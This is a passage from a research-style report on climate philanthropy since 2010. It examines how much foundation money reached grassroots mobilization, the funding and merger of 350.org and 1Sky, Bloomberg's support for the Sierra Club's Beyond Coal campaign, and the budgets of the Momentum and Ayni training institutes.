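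Donors had turned away from carbon pricing. Advocacy for cap and trade or a carbon tax received about $740,000 in five years. The concentration of grants changed much less. Twenty organizations received $230 million, or 41% of the total (Nisbet again writes "more than half").

### How much went to mobilization

Nisbet's broadest relevant category is communication, media and mobilization, which took $151.5 million:

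$151.5 million ÷ $556.7 million ≈ 27%.

The category also includes news organizations, opinion polling, conferences and teacher training, so this figure alone doesn't show that donors heeded the post-mortems. The largest item in the category is $20 million from the Skoll Global Threats Fund to Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection, mostly a communications group.

A narrower category within it, "public mobilization, activism, organizing" on climate, received $23.3 million, or about 4% of all the money. Similar categories covered renewable energy ($15 million), fracking ($3.7 million) and the fossil fuel industry generally ($1.5 million). Another $42.2 million went to opposing coal, much of it to the Sierra Club. Some of that money paid for local organizing, but Nisbet coded it as action against the industry.

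| What counts as mobilization | Amount, 2011–2015 | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| All communication, media and mobilization | $151.5 million | 27% |
| The four mobilization lines plus every anti-coal grant | $85.7 million | 15% |
| The four mobilization lines | $43.5 million | 8% |
| Climate and renewable energy mobilization | $38.3 million | 7% |
| Climate mobilization only | $23.3 million | 4% |
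| Climate mobilization without its two largest recipients | $5.3 million | 1% |

The last row excludes two recipients. The MacArthur Foundation gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, a large conservation group, to mobilize voters on climate, and Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental organizations. All the other groups across the country, including 350.org and many smaller ones, shared $5.3 million over five years, or roughly $1.5 million a year in 2026 dollars.

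The 1% figure is slightly unfair to the funders because it covers only one of the four lines. The Partnership Project also received $8.3 million of the renewable energy money. Subtracting both that and the earlier $18 million leaves about $17 million across all four lines, or 3% of the total. The largest identifiable part of the remainder is $3.3 million for Re-AMP, a network of more than 150 groups in the Midwest.

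A reasonable estimate of the share foundations spent on getting the public to act is 7% or 8%, though the true share is somewhat higher because of the coal campaign. The 1% to 3% figure is a better guide to whether new public groups could raise money from large foundations. None of the figures separates out organizing, whose share must have been even smaller.

It is also unclear how much the donors changed after 2010. Nisbet concluded that they had responded to calls for more mobilization. Public education and mobilization together received 9% of the money in the earlier count, and 10% in 2011 to 2015 for climate and renewable energy. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier one includes the full value of grants that were only partly for these purposes, so the real increase is larger than it looks. Still, foundations were already funding work aimed at the public before 2010.

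Some of the most visible activism of these years barely appears in the grants. The campaign to get institutions to drop their fossil fuel investments received $1.3 million, and opposition to the Keystone XL oil pipeline only $155,000, although 350.org and its allies were bringing tens of thousands of people to rallies. Nisbet suggests that broader grants, other foundations or individual donors may have paid for this work. One individual, the billionaire Tom Steyer, spent $150 million over successive elections to mobilize climate voters for Democrats, more than three times the total of the four mobilization lines. Foundation records alone therefore cannot show that a movement grew without money.

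The Citizens' Climate Lobby is a clearer case of a public group growing before large foundations funded it. It began in about 2008, and volunteers in its local chapters lobby members of Congress of both parties for a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to households. MacArthur and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation started supporting its charitable arm around 2016, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, and by 2018 the group had chapters in every congressional district and had held nearly 1,400 meetings with members of Congress in the previous year. Smaller donors must have paid for its early years, so the case shows only that a group could build a national membership without major foundation grants.

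### The grassroots share since 2015

Climate philanthropy has grown greatly since Nisbet's second count. *Climate Philanthropy Under Pressure* (Evard, 2025) cites ClimateWorks estimates that foundation funding rose from $1.7 billion in 2019 to about $4.8 billion in 2023. These totals are worldwide, so they aren't directly comparable with the $556.7 million.

There is no comparable figure for the share reaching grassroots groups in 2025 or 2026. *Voicing the Power of Climate Justice* describes environmental and climate justice organizations as still among the least funded in environmental philanthropy, but gives no percentage. The most recent usable figures are old. Nisbet's range is 1% to 8%, depending on the definition, and the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy's 2012 figure is 15% for all environmental giving. Even if the share has not grown, the dollar amount may have. One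 percent of $4.8 billion is $48 million a year, more than the four mobilization lines received in total from 2011 to 2015.

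## 350.org and 1Sky, 2007 to 2012

350.org grew largely outside the big foundation programs, which spent little on mobilization. It began as a campaign by one writer and six young people from Middlebury College in Vermont, and by 2012 it had 25 employees and spent $2.9 million a year. In the same years, a group of funders and advocates designed 1Sky to mobilize Americans for a federal climate law, and within months the campaign had a pledge of $1 million. The two merged in 2011.

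### Step It Up

Bill McKibben, a scholar-in-residence at Middlebury, had written *The End of Nature* (1989), the first book on climate change for a general audience. In late summer 2006 he joined students on a five-day march across Vermont. Middlebury College credits a student club, the Sunday Night Group, with organizing it. That October six seniors and recent graduates asked McKibben to help them do something bigger. He proposed a national day of local demonstrations where everyone would ask Congress to cut carbon emissions by 80% by 2050. They called it Step It Up and scheduled it for April 14, 2007.

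The team asked people to plan their own rallies and list them on a website, which kept a running count by state. McKibben recruited readers through a weekly column in the environmental magazine Grist, while the others cold-called churches and environmental groups, according to GOOD's *Students of Change*. Large organizations such as the Sierra Club and Greenpeace also helped. Less than a month after the launch, people were planning more than 550 events in 47 states. One of the six, Will Bates, told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that Step It Up was "not really an organization." The final count was more than 1,400 events in all 50 states, according to *Step It Up battles climate change* (Janis, 2007). The campaign held a second day of action that November.

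The cost of Step It Up is uncertain. Six people worked for months from an office in Burlington and applied for grants, so somebody was probably paying for at least rent and food. By early 2008 Step It Up was a project of the Sustainable Markets Foundation, a fiscal sponsor in New York. *Rockefellers’ 1Sky Unveils the New 350.org* (Morningstar, 2011), an angry attack on both groups with useful lists of grants, gives the sponsor's total spending for 2007 as $1.25 million. If the sponsor already held Step It Up's money that year, the campaign cost less than that, and probably far less. Even the full $1.25 million would come to about $900 per event.

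Such a response to so little organization suggests that many people already wanted to act. The timing was also unusually good. An equally skilled team might have found far fewer volunteers two years later, after public concern had fallen during the recession.

### How funders designed 1Sky

1Sky took shape at three retreats in 2007. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund gave $10,000 for the first, in April, and hosted the second at its Pocantico conference center in July. At the July retreat, participants chose the name with help from a branding company, received communications advice from an advertising agency, and settled the group's policy platform. In September 1Sky hired a campaign director, and former president Bill Clinton announced the campaign at his annual conference for donors. In December the Rockefeller Brothers Fund pledged $1 million over two years. The separate Rockefeller Family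 Fund acted as fiscal sponsor until 1Sky became an independent charity in October 2008.

Most of the money came from institutions. In its first year 1Sky raised about $2 million from foundations and corporations and $374,000 from individuals. In its second year the institutional share was almost 90%. Morningstar's list of grants from the two Rockefeller funds totals $2.1 million through the end of 2009. The MacArthur Foundation's *1Sky* page records another $250,000 in 2008. SourceWatch's *1Sky* lists 40 donors, including the Energy Foundation.

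By 2011 1Sky's website was advertising a team of 38, including 21 organizers, and more than 4,200 volunteer "Climate Precinct Captains" spread over most congressional districts. The staff number looks high, because a tax return that probably covers 1Sky for part of that year shows total pay and benefits of $810,000, or about $21,000 each for 38 people. Some of them may have worked part-time or on contract, or the website may have been out of date. The precinct captains suggest that a campaign that had a donor before it had members could still recruit many volunteers.

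Northrop and Bailey wrote that the fund had hoped to unite business, religious, youth and other groups working on climate, and that 1Sky succeeded "in some respects." They thought the difficulty was that each member group was trying to build itself up while also coordinating with the others. This is a mild verdict on a campaign for a law that did not pass, and Bailey was not neutral, having helped create 1Sky and served on its board.

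The volunteers and the funders had ties from the start. In its first annual report, 1Sky thanked McKibben and three of the Step It Up organizers for "absolutely essential roles" in its creation, and the November 2007 rallies promoted its platform. When McKibben introduced 350.org to supporters in April 2008, he asked them to keep working with 1Sky and to think of the new group as its "global arm." The main difference between the groups was that McKibben and the students had tried their plan in public before they had a large donor, while 1Sky's founders worked out a name, a platform and a budget before looking for supporters.

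### The first budgets

350.org was named after climate scientist James Hansen's estimate that the safe limit for carbon dioxide in the air is 350 parts per million or less. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund gave $100,000 for the project in March 2008, and the Family Fund added $40,000 that year. McKibben also asked for small donations to hire organizers abroad, and some supporters promised $350 from their government stimulus checks.

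350.org held its first global day of action on October 24, 2009, before the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen. People in 181 countries took part, according to the group's own history, *Our Impact*. In October 2010 the group held a Global Work Party, for which volunteers planted trees and installed solar panels. Both used the Step It Up method, in which a small central team chose the date and message and local people did nearly everything else.

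Published figures put 2009 revenue at $1,661,440 for 350.org and $3,425,549 for 1Sky. Morningstar took both from Nisbet's *Climate Shift*, which drew on annual reports and tax returns. The 1Sky figure matches its second annual report, where $3,061,500 from institutions made up 89.5% of income, implying a total of about $3.42 million. The 350.org figure is plausible for a group of that size, but it is harder to confirm because the group's money was still in its sponsor's accounts and there is no separate Form 990 to check it against.

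Tax returns listed under 350.org go back to 2008, but the early ones are probably 1Sky's rather than the missing accounts. The return for the year to September 2012, which Civic Intelligence's *350Org* reproduces, gives contributions of $1.64 million for fiscal 2008, $1.93 million for 2009 and $1.40 million for 2010, none of which matches either published figure. A grant record on LittleSis shows that 350.org was still receiving Rockefeller money through its sponsor in June 2010, and InfluenceWatch reports that 1Sky's filings now appear under 350.org. The merged group seems to have kept 350.org's name and 1Sky's legal registration.

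If so, the same return can be used to work out what 1Sky spent. US law lets a charity of this size spend $225,000 on lobbying if its budget is $1.5 million, plus 5% of anything above that. The return gives the limit for each of the previous three years, so the calculation can run backward. For the year to September 2009 the limit was $282,706, which implies spending of

$1,500,000 + ($282,706 − $225,000) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $2,654,000.

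The same calculation gives spending of about $2.19 million for the following year. For 2012, when the return reports spending directly, the calculation comes within $10 of the reported figure.

In 2026 dollars, 1Sky's 2009 spending was about $4.2 million and 350.org's 2009 revenue was $2.6 million. Contributions to 1Sky fell by more than a quarter in the year to September 2010, as the Senate bill was failing, although the group's lobbying costs more than doubled to $105,000. Donors who had funded a campaign to pass one law had less reason to keep giving once it could no longer pass.

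The two groups' results are hard to compare. 350.org had a smaller income and produced a much more visible event, but the number of countries that took part is a poor measure of the pressure on any one government. The Copenhagen conference ended without the binding treaty that 350.org wanted, and 1Sky's bill did not pass the Senate.

### The merger

350.org and 1Sky announced their merger in April 2011. In *A BIG Announcement*, an email to supporters, Boeve, Butler, McKibben and colleagues (2011) counted more than 5,000 demonstrations that the two groups had coordinated in the United States over three years, and admitted that "we haven’t been winning enough." May Boeve, one of the six Step It Up organizers, became executive director of the combined group, and McKibben chaired its board. The group now planned to confront fossil fuel companies and the politicians who supported them, and to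 focus less on a single bill.

On paper, the volunteers' group had absorbed the funders' group, since the combined group took its name and was led by its director and founder. But people from 1Sky's circle stayed. KC Golden, 1Sky's former treasurer, and Jay Halfon, a director of 350.org's old fiscal sponsor, were both on the five-member board in 2012. Betsy Taylor, who had chaired 1Sky's board, became president of the combined group's small 501(c)(4) arm.

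The table below gives the accounts for each year. Figures from 2011 onward come from ProPublica's *350 Org*, a database of tax returns. The 2011 figures probably cover 1Sky alone until April and the combined group afterward, so fiscal 2012 is the first full year of figures for the combined group.

| Period | Main actions | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Launch of 350.org | In sponsor's accounts | In sponsor's accounts |
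| 2009 | Day of action in 181 countries | $1.66 million | In sponsor's accounts |
| 2010 | Global Work Party | In sponsor's accounts | In sponsor's accounts |
| Year to September 2011 | Merger with 1Sky; Keystone XL arrests | $3.01 million | $2.15 million |
| Year to September 2012 | Keystone XL rally; day of action on climate disasters | $3.63 million | $2.87 million |
| Year to September 2013 | Divestment tour; training of 600 activists in Istanbul | $6.54 million | $5.20 million |

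### Keystone XL, divestment and what the budget paid for

Keystone XL was a planned pipeline to carry up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada's tar sands to the United States. It needed a federal permit, so campaigners could press President Obama for a decision he could make without Congress. In August and September 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people, including Boeve, during two weeks of sit-ins outside the White House. About 10,000 people rallied there that November. Obama then delayed the permit for further review. The fight lasted another decade, until President Biden revoked the permit in 2021. Many other groups took part, including Native American nations and Nebraska landowners.

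In the fall of 2012, McKibben launched the divestment campaign, aimed at universities, churches and cities, with a speaking tour called Do the Math. The tour sold out in 22 cities, and within months there were campaigns on more than 340 campuses. Because the tour began after September 2012, its costs fall under the following year's $5.2 million budget.

Just before that jump, 350.org spent $1.88 million, or 65% of its total spending, on its field program in the United States and abroad, according to its 2012 return. It spent $364,000 on web work and $225,000 on communications. It paid consultants $988,000, more than the $834,000 in pay and benefits for all 25 employees, so the head count understates how many people the budget supported. Only $97,000, about 3% of spending, was listed for training volunteers. Some field salaries must have paid for training too, but judging by these accounts,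 350.org was still mainly a mobilizing group. Until July 2012 it had planned only three to six months ahead. That summer it adopted its first three-year plan, which gave more attention to developing leaders.

350.org's revenue rose by 80% in the year after fiscal 2012. The Keystone protests and the early success of the divestment tour probably attracted donors, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Some donors may have given to fund campaigns the group had already planned.

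### Rockefeller money and the "foundation creation" claim

Morningstar said that the rich had "bought and paid for" the movement. Some conservative critics made a similar charge a few years later. The Washington Times (2014) reported an interview in which McKibben, apparently reluctant to name donors, said that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund "gave us some money right when we were starting out" and called it "a great ally in this fight." The story relied on Oil Sands Fact Check, a group whose funders included fossil fuel companies. It presented the remark as evidence of hypocrisy because the Rockefeller fortune came from Standard Oil.

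The grant dates support McKibben's account. The first recorded Rockefeller grant to the group came in March 2008, a month before 350.org announced itself and eleven months after the 1,400 Step It Up events. A foundation could not have created a network that already spanned the country unless it had also funded Step It Up, and there is no sign of that. The weak point in this argument is that the source and size of the early grants for Step It Up are unknown.

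Most of 350.org's early budget did not come from Rockefeller money. The 2009 grants for 350.org in Morningstar's list total $175,000, or 11% of that year's revenue. The list also includes $200,000 for a "climate accountability project" at the same fiscal sponsor, which would raise the share to 23% if counted as 350.org's. Multi-year accounting could change these percentages somewhat, but not enough for Rockefeller money to make up most of the budget.

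Other foundations matter more to the critics' case. For the year to September 2012, 350.org thanked 50 foundations and similar donors, at least 11 of which had also supported 1Sky. Only one of them, the Oak Foundation, had sponsored "Design to Win", so this was mostly a different and smaller set of donors than the one that backed cap and trade. Judging by the 2012 return, the money was also fairly concentrated. Over five years, at least 31% of contributions came from private donors who had each given more than about $232,000, though the figures for the early part of that period are probably 1Sky's.

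A related accusation was that 350.org only looked like an amateur group. The Washington Times quoted the writer Vivian Krause, who had called it a multimillion-dollar campaign whose staff earned "six-digit salaries." The description of its size is fair for 2013, but the salary claim does not fit the 2012 return, which shows no one earning more than $100,000 and executive pay totaling $53,000. The 2011 return lists $144,000 in executive pay. If much of that went to 1Sky's leaders, the claim may come from confusing the two groups' accounts.

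350.org's *Our Impact* also leaves out part of the story. It traces the group to "a small group of university friends" in 2008, which makes its founding sound more accidental than it was. The friends had a famous author with a national column, a student club with two years' experience, help from the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, and a fiscal sponsor that could accept grants from the start. Few volunteer groups begin with so many advantages, most of which would not appear in a budget.

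The record best supports an account between the two claims. The public turned out before any known large grant, and foundation money then turned a temporary campaign into an organization with paid staff. 1Sky is a better example of a group created by foundations. It also found thousands of volunteers, but it could recruit people Step It Up had already brought together, so its success does not show what money could have done without that earlier organizing.

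### Growth and cuts since 2013

350.org's spending reached $8.3 million in the year to September 2014, $2.6 million more than its revenue. That September it helped lead the People's Climate March, which drew about 400,000 people in New York. Its revenue nearly doubled the next year, to $11.3 million. By early 2017 it had about 100 staff worldwide, according to *Bill McKibben*, Marcel's profile for a Vermont business magazine. Marcel also wrote that much of the budget came from the "Rockefeller Family Foundation", without giving an amount.

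The growth was uneven. In the year to September 2019, which ended with the global climate strikes, spending jumped to $25.2 million while revenue fell to $15 million, and the group lost about three-quarters of its reserves. Revenue recovered to $25.2 million in 2020 and fell every year after that.

| Year to September | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $19.2 million | $15.5 million | $15.0 million |
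| 2019 | $15.0 million | $25.2 million | $3.8 million |
| 2020 | $25.2 million | $19.4 million | $8.9 million |
| 2022 | $21.5 million | $19.1 million | $15.2 million |
| 2023 | $19.6 million | $21.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2024 | $19.5 million | $22.8 million | $9.7 million |

At the group's 2024 rate of spending, $9.7 million would last about five months. ProPublica's *350 Org Action Fund* shows that Boeve left in September 2024 after more than 13 years in charge, and that Anne Jellema took over in January 2025. Two more of the original six, Jeremy Osborn and Will Bates, joined the board of the lobbying arm in April 2025.

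By its own count, 350.org helped bring out more than 210,000 people in over 85 countries for a day of action called Draw the Line in September 2025. Two months later it temporarily suspended its programs in the United States and some other countries because its income had fallen.

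## Bloomberg's money and the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign

In July 2011, a month before the Keystone XL arrests began, Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire mayor of New York City, promised the Sierra Club $50 million over four years for Beyond Coal, its campaign to close coal-fired power plants. His gift alone provided $12.5 million a year, more than four times 350.org's total spending in fiscal 2012. The campaign could afford to employ many organizers and lawyers for years. Utilities have since closed or agreed to close almost three-quarters of US coal plants, but cheap natural gas and federal pollution rules also pushed them to do so.

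### The campaign before 2011

In 2001 a White House task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney called for many new coal plants. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charity, puts the number at 150, while the journalist Michael Grunwald, who spent a month inside the Beyond Coal campaign in 2015, puts it at 200 (Grunwald, in *Can the war on coal still be won?*). The Sierra Club responded in 2002 with a three-person campaign that helped residents fight the proposed plants one at a time. By mid-2011 the campaign had about 100 full-time staff in 15 states, worked with hundreds of other organizations, and took credit for stopping 153 plants. Utilities would probably have cancelled many of those plants anyway, because after the 2008 financial crisis they lowered their forecasts of electricity demand and struggled to justify building anything.

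The gas industry paid for part of this growth. Michael Brune, who became the club's executive director in 2010, later disclosed that the club had received more than $26 million since 2007 from individuals or subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a large gas company. In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, he says both sides wanted the country to stop burning coal. Time magazine, excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ 2012), reported that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive and helped fund Beyond Coal. Spread evenly, the total came to at least $7 million a year. That was large for this field. According to Global Energy Monitor's *Philanthropy and the No-Coal Movement*, the "Design to Win" consultants estimated all philanthropic spending on reducing the need for coal at $15 million a year in 2007.

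The gas donations caused trouble inside the club. Fracking alarmed several local chapters, and volunteers recalled in Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012) that when they lobbied the national board against it, they were repeatedly told gas was needed as a "bridge fuel". In August 2010 the board ended the arrangement on Brune's recommendation, and the club says it gave up another $30 million in promised gifts. Members did not learn of the money until February 2012. Bloomberg's gift came eleven months after the gas donations stopped, so some of it may have replaced lost income rather than paying for new work.

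### What Bloomberg gave

Bloomberg had seen the Sierra Club as radicals hostile to business, and he set conditions: maps of every coal plant in the country, details of each plant's pollution controls, and better ways to measure the campaign's progress (Bruno, in *Michael Bloomberg's data-driven war on coal*, citing Politico). The sums below come from his charity's announcements, and the first three match the figures on the club's own pages.

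| Announced | Commitment | In 2026 dollars | Recipient | Plants retired or due to retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | $50 million over four years | $75 million | Sierra Club | Nearly 10% of the fleet |
| April 2015 | $30 million | $43 million | Sierra Club | 187 |
| October 2017 | $64 million | $88 million | Sierra Club and other groups | 259 |
| June 2019 | $500 million | $660 million | Beyond Carbon | 289 |
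| September 2023 | $500 million | $550 million | Beyond Carbon | 372 |

The first gift was meant to cover a third of a projected four-year budget of $150 million. That budget averaged $37.5 million a year ($56 million in 2026 dollars), about 13 times what 350.org spent in fiscal 2012. The club planned to double the campaign's full-time staff to 200, expand it from 15 states to 45, and raise the club's count of members and supporters from 1.4 million to 2.4 million. Clean Energy Works had also employed 200 organizers in 2009, but solely to help pass one bill.

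The budget comes to $187,500 a year for each of the 200 staff, well above an organizer's pay. But it also had to cover advertising, technical research and court cases, which Bloomberg Philanthropies listed among the campaign's tactics in 2015 alongside community organizing. The 2011 announcement gives only a total for staff, so the split between organizers and lawyers is unclear.

In 2015 more than a dozen other funders, including the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, aimed to match Bloomberg's second gift with up to $30 million. The Sierra Club was the largest recipient in Nisbet's count of foundation grants from 2011 to 2015.

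The club's share of the money is harder to determine after 2015. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Announces $64 Million in New Funding to Move America Beyond Coal* (2017) also lists the Energy Foundation, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and three other groups as recipients, most of them better known for insider work than for organizing. The first three commitments total $144 million, but a 2021 estimate puts Bloomberg's support for Beyond Coal at more than $174 million. The $30 million difference equals the 2015 match, so the higher figure may include other donors' money.

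Beyond Carbon, the billion-dollar successor, has much wider aims. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael Bloomberg Launches Beyond Carbon, the Largest-Ever Coordinated Campaign Against Climate Change* describes plans to close every coal plant by 2030, block new gas plants, pass state clean energy laws and help elect sympathetic candidates. The billion dollars is therefore not all for closing coal plants, let alone for organizing. In June 2026 Bloomberg announced another $590 million in environmental commitments, according to SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026). A $285 million clean energy pledge that month focuses on emerging economies, so some of his new giving is for work abroad (Pakistan Today's *Bloomberg commits $285m for clean energy* (2026)).

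### How staff worked on one plant

The campaign's method depended on a rule in many US states that a utility cannot raise its prices without permission from a public commission. When a new pollution rule forces the owner of an old coal plant to install expensive equipment, the owner asks the commission to let customers pay for it. If the commission refuses, closing the plant may be cheaper. Campaigners therefore had only a few officials to persuade before a scheduled decision.

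Grunwald followed one such case in 2015, over the Sooner plant in northern Oklahoma. Its owner, Oklahoma Gas & Electric, wanted the largest rate increase in the state's history to pay for upgrades. The plant was a typical target for the campaign, because staff went after the least efficient plants first.

At the commission hearing, Sierra Club lawyer Kristin Henry got a company executive to admit under oath that coal shipped from Wyoming already cost more per kilowatt-hour than Oklahoma wind power, which other utilities were buying. Henry then turned to the company's cost forecast, which assumed no new regulation of coal for 30 years, although the federal government was completing four new rules that year. She asked nothing about climate change or health. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of industrial companies made the same case about prices, and later in 2015 the commission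 rejected the plan.

The club still lost. Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, appealed, and the commission reversed itself under political pressure. "We win on the economics," Henry told Grunwald, but "sometimes we lose on the politics." Henry took the case to the state supreme court and won in 2018, but by then the ruling hardly mattered. The company went ahead with the upgrades, and the commission eventually let it charge customers for them. The plant stayed open and, by the Sierra Club's estimate, earned $1.2 billion less over five years than the company had predicted.

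A successful case ends with a retirement date for the coal plant. In Minnesota, campaign staff helped press Xcel Energy to commit to closing all its coal plants in the state by 2030. Once a utility commits to a date, it can plan replacement power and stop spending on the old plant, which makes the decision harder to reverse.

Outside the hearing room, organizers tried to influence the same decisions by recruiting people local officials would listen to. The 2015 announcement describes city council members, doctors and religious leaders leading local campaigns that mobilized "thousands of Americans" in dozens of cities and towns. That is a modest turnout for so many places, and far fewer people than 350.org was bringing to single marches, but it could be enough because a few dozen residents can fill a utility hearing. In 2011 the charity credited the campaign with mobilizing hundreds of thousands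 of people to support clean air and water rules, a number that presumably includes people who signed petitions or submitted written comments.

Beyond Coal paid for all three kinds of work at once. In Oklahoma, the insider work seems to have decided the hearing, but it later failed for lack of political support. This is some evidence that organizing helps, but a larger local campaign might not have changed the result in a state where fossil fuel companies had so much influence.

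### How many plants closed

The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* page counts 390 of the 530 plants on its original list as retired or due to retire, and 140 as active. The Environmental Defense Fund counts 184 coal plants in operation (*Coal Costs Americans*). Much of the difference of 44 is probably plants that are due to retire but still running, though the two groups may also define a plant differently. Coal's share of US electricity has fallen from about half in 2010 to roughly one-seventh, by Grunwald's figures, or 17% by the Environmental Defense Fund's.

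The pace has slowed as the money has grown. Utilities added about 29 plants a year to the list between April 2015 and October 2017, about 20 a year between June 2019 and September 2023, and only 18 in total since then. The weakest plants closed first, and the remaining ones have stronger owners or stronger political protection, so the slowdown does not show that Beyond Carbon's money was wasted. For the same reason, dividing the early grants by the early closures does not give a reliable estimate of what it will cost to close another plant.

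### What closed them

Market forces are the common explanation for coal's decline. Tierney (2023), a review of the coal industry, attributes it largely to low natural gas prices and flat demand for electricity. Coal-fired generation fell by nearly half over a decade, while gas, wind and solar power made up the difference. In a factsheet for the Paris climate conference, the Sierra Club (2015) listed "historically low natural gas prices" among the reasons for that year's fall in coal use. In 2017 Bloomberg said that local campaigns had "combined with market forces", but the 2023 announcement credits his campaigns with helping to achieve more than 80% of all US emissions cuts since 2010.

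Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, tried to separate the causes. They studied US coal units (a plant usually has several) from January 2008 to September 2016, when 348 of them retired or switched to gas. They used an accelerated failure time model, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the time until a unit closes. In a summary for The Conversation, they report these effects:

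| Factor | Estimated effect on a unit's working life |
|---|---|
| Beyond Coal chose the unit as a target | Just over two years shorter |
| The federal Cross-State Air Pollution Rule applied | About 21 months shorter |
| High average use of renewable energy in the region | About 15 months shorter |
| Low natural gas prices | No significant effect |
| New adoption of renewable energy | No significant effect |

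The campaign had the largest effect on each unit it targeted, but the federal rule limiting pollution that blows across state lines had the largest effect overall because it covered more units. The rule removed an estimated 1,170 years of operation, which at 21 months per unit implies nearly 670 units.

This is the best evidence that the campaign mattered, but it has weaknesses. Beyond Coal targeted inefficient plants, so unless the model fully accounted for their problems, its estimate of the campaign's effect includes closures that were already coming. The surprising result for gas may also reflect the method, because gas became cheap across most of the country at about the same time, and comparing units is a poor way to detect a pressure that affects nearly all of them. The causes also overlap. Henry's argument in Oklahoma depended on federal rules and cheap alternatives, but a utility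 might have ignored those facts if nobody had raised them at a hearing.

Even at face value, the estimate implies a much smaller effect than the donor's claims suggest. A coal unit normally runs for 50 to 60 years. If the campaign brought its closure forward by two years, it deserves credit for avoiding two years of pollution, not all the unit's future emissions. Across hundreds of units, that is still a large reduction. Drake and York estimate that all the accelerated retirements they studied, from every cause, had the same effect as taking 38 million cars off the road.

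Their study also leaves out the plants that were never built. A new plant in 2005 could have operated past 2050, so stopping one may have avoided far more pollution than retiring an old one slightly early. If the club stopped even a small share of the 153 plants it claims, the campaign may have had its greatest effect before Bloomberg gave anything, while its staff was growing from three to 100.

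### Delays and reversals in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has begun keeping coal plants open after their owners decided to close them. Consumers Energy had approval to retire its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, the Department of Energy used emergency powers to order the plant to keep running, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously struck down the first order because the department had not shown a real emergency (Greene 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*). The department issued a seventh order two months later. The owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton 2026).

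The department has also issued emergency orders for coal plants in Indiana, Colorado and Florida (for Florida, see *Energy Secretary Saves Coal-Fired Generation from Going Offline in Florida*, 2026). In June 2026 it announced about $700 million for the industry, including support for two new coal plants and for extending the lives of a dozen others (Rodas, *Trump Funds Two New Coal Plants and Extends Another Dozen*, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund counts 90 plants that get some form of federal help, including exemptions from pollution rules.

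Flat demand for electricity made the campaign's early victories easier, but demand is rising again, partly because of AI data centers, and some utilities are therefore reconsidering plans to replace coal with renewable power. Grunwald thinks the campaign is now unlikely to end US coal use by 2030. Its staff now spend as much effort on getting utilities to build clean power as on closing old plants.

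The Sierra Club is also in poor shape to respond. It has lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019 and has held three rounds of layoffs since 2022, according to a New York Times article excerpted in SEJ's *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. That leaves about 1.6 million, not many more than the 1.4 million it had before Bloomberg's first gift. Bloomberg was still giving to the club in early 2026, according to Semafor's *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump*.

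## Training institutes that prepared climate organizers

In June 2014, while the Sierra Club was using Bloomberg's money to hire organizers, a few activists began teaching volunteers how to build protest movements with very few staff. Their training institute, Momentum, spent less than $400,000 in 2018, while 350.org spent $15.5 million in roughly the same year. That November, Momentum's best-known trainees, the founders of the Sunrise Movement, made the Green New Deal, a plan for large federal spending on clean energy and jobs, a national issue. There is little evidence that the training caused Sunrise's growth, but if it did, it cost very little.

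Training institutes teach a method that people can use for many causes, whereas campaign groups choose a target and try to win. The institutes also introduce possible founders to each other and help them design an organization before they announce it. This work comes before the first protest, so it rarely appears in a new group's own accounts.

### Momentum and the Ayni Institute

Momentum's co-founders, Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra, both trained in slow, conventional organizing and then saw crowds they could not explain with what they had learned. Engler had been building up local meetings when the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization brought hundreds of people to the next meeting. Saavedra, who moved from Peru to Boston as a child, campaigned for young undocumented immigrants at protests of about 200 people. In 2006, according to The Ecologist's *Movement power*,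 200,000 people marched in Los Angeles.

Saavedra also founded the Ayni Institute, which says it held its first training in 2012 and incubated Momentum, among other projects, according to Movement Metrics Research's *Ayni Institute & Momentum*. Cultures of Resistance's *Movement Mastery* dates the start of the training series that included Momentum to June 2014. Momentum became a separate charity in 2017. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Momentum Community*.

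| Year | Revenue | Spending | Salaries | Fees from trainings and other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $516,000 | $397,000 | $110,000 | $44,000 |
| 2019 | $637,000 | $577,000 | $242,000 | $163,000 |
| 2020 | $1,477,000 | $653,000 | $331,000 | $57,000 |
| 2021 | $742,000 | $733,000 | $433,000 | $0 |
| 2022 | $1,389,000 | $1,229,000 | $602,000 | $20,000 |
| 2023 | $1,981,000 | $1,506,000 | $793,000 | $84,000 |
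| 2024 | $1,401,000 | $1,625,000 | $582,000 | $35,000 |

Momentum's 2018 budget was about $535,000 in 2026 dollars. The executive director earned $60,300 that year and the other employees earned $49,500 combined, so Momentum probably had the equivalent of two full-time staff. By 2022 it had 11 employees, according to Cause IQ's *Momentum Community*.

Grants and donations paid for most of this work, but none of the foundation grants with a stated purpose were for climate work. The Ford Foundation gave $50,000 in 2020 under headings such as civic participation. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds much AI safety work, made two grants through its criminal justice program. It gave Momentum $25,000 to train Black organizers and Ayni $480,000 over three years to study the history and strategy of social movements. Ayni's largest recorded funder is the Silicon Valley Community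 Foundation, which gave $920,000 in two grants (Kindora's *AYNI INSTITUTE INC*). That foundation mostly manages money for individual donors, so the original source is unclear.

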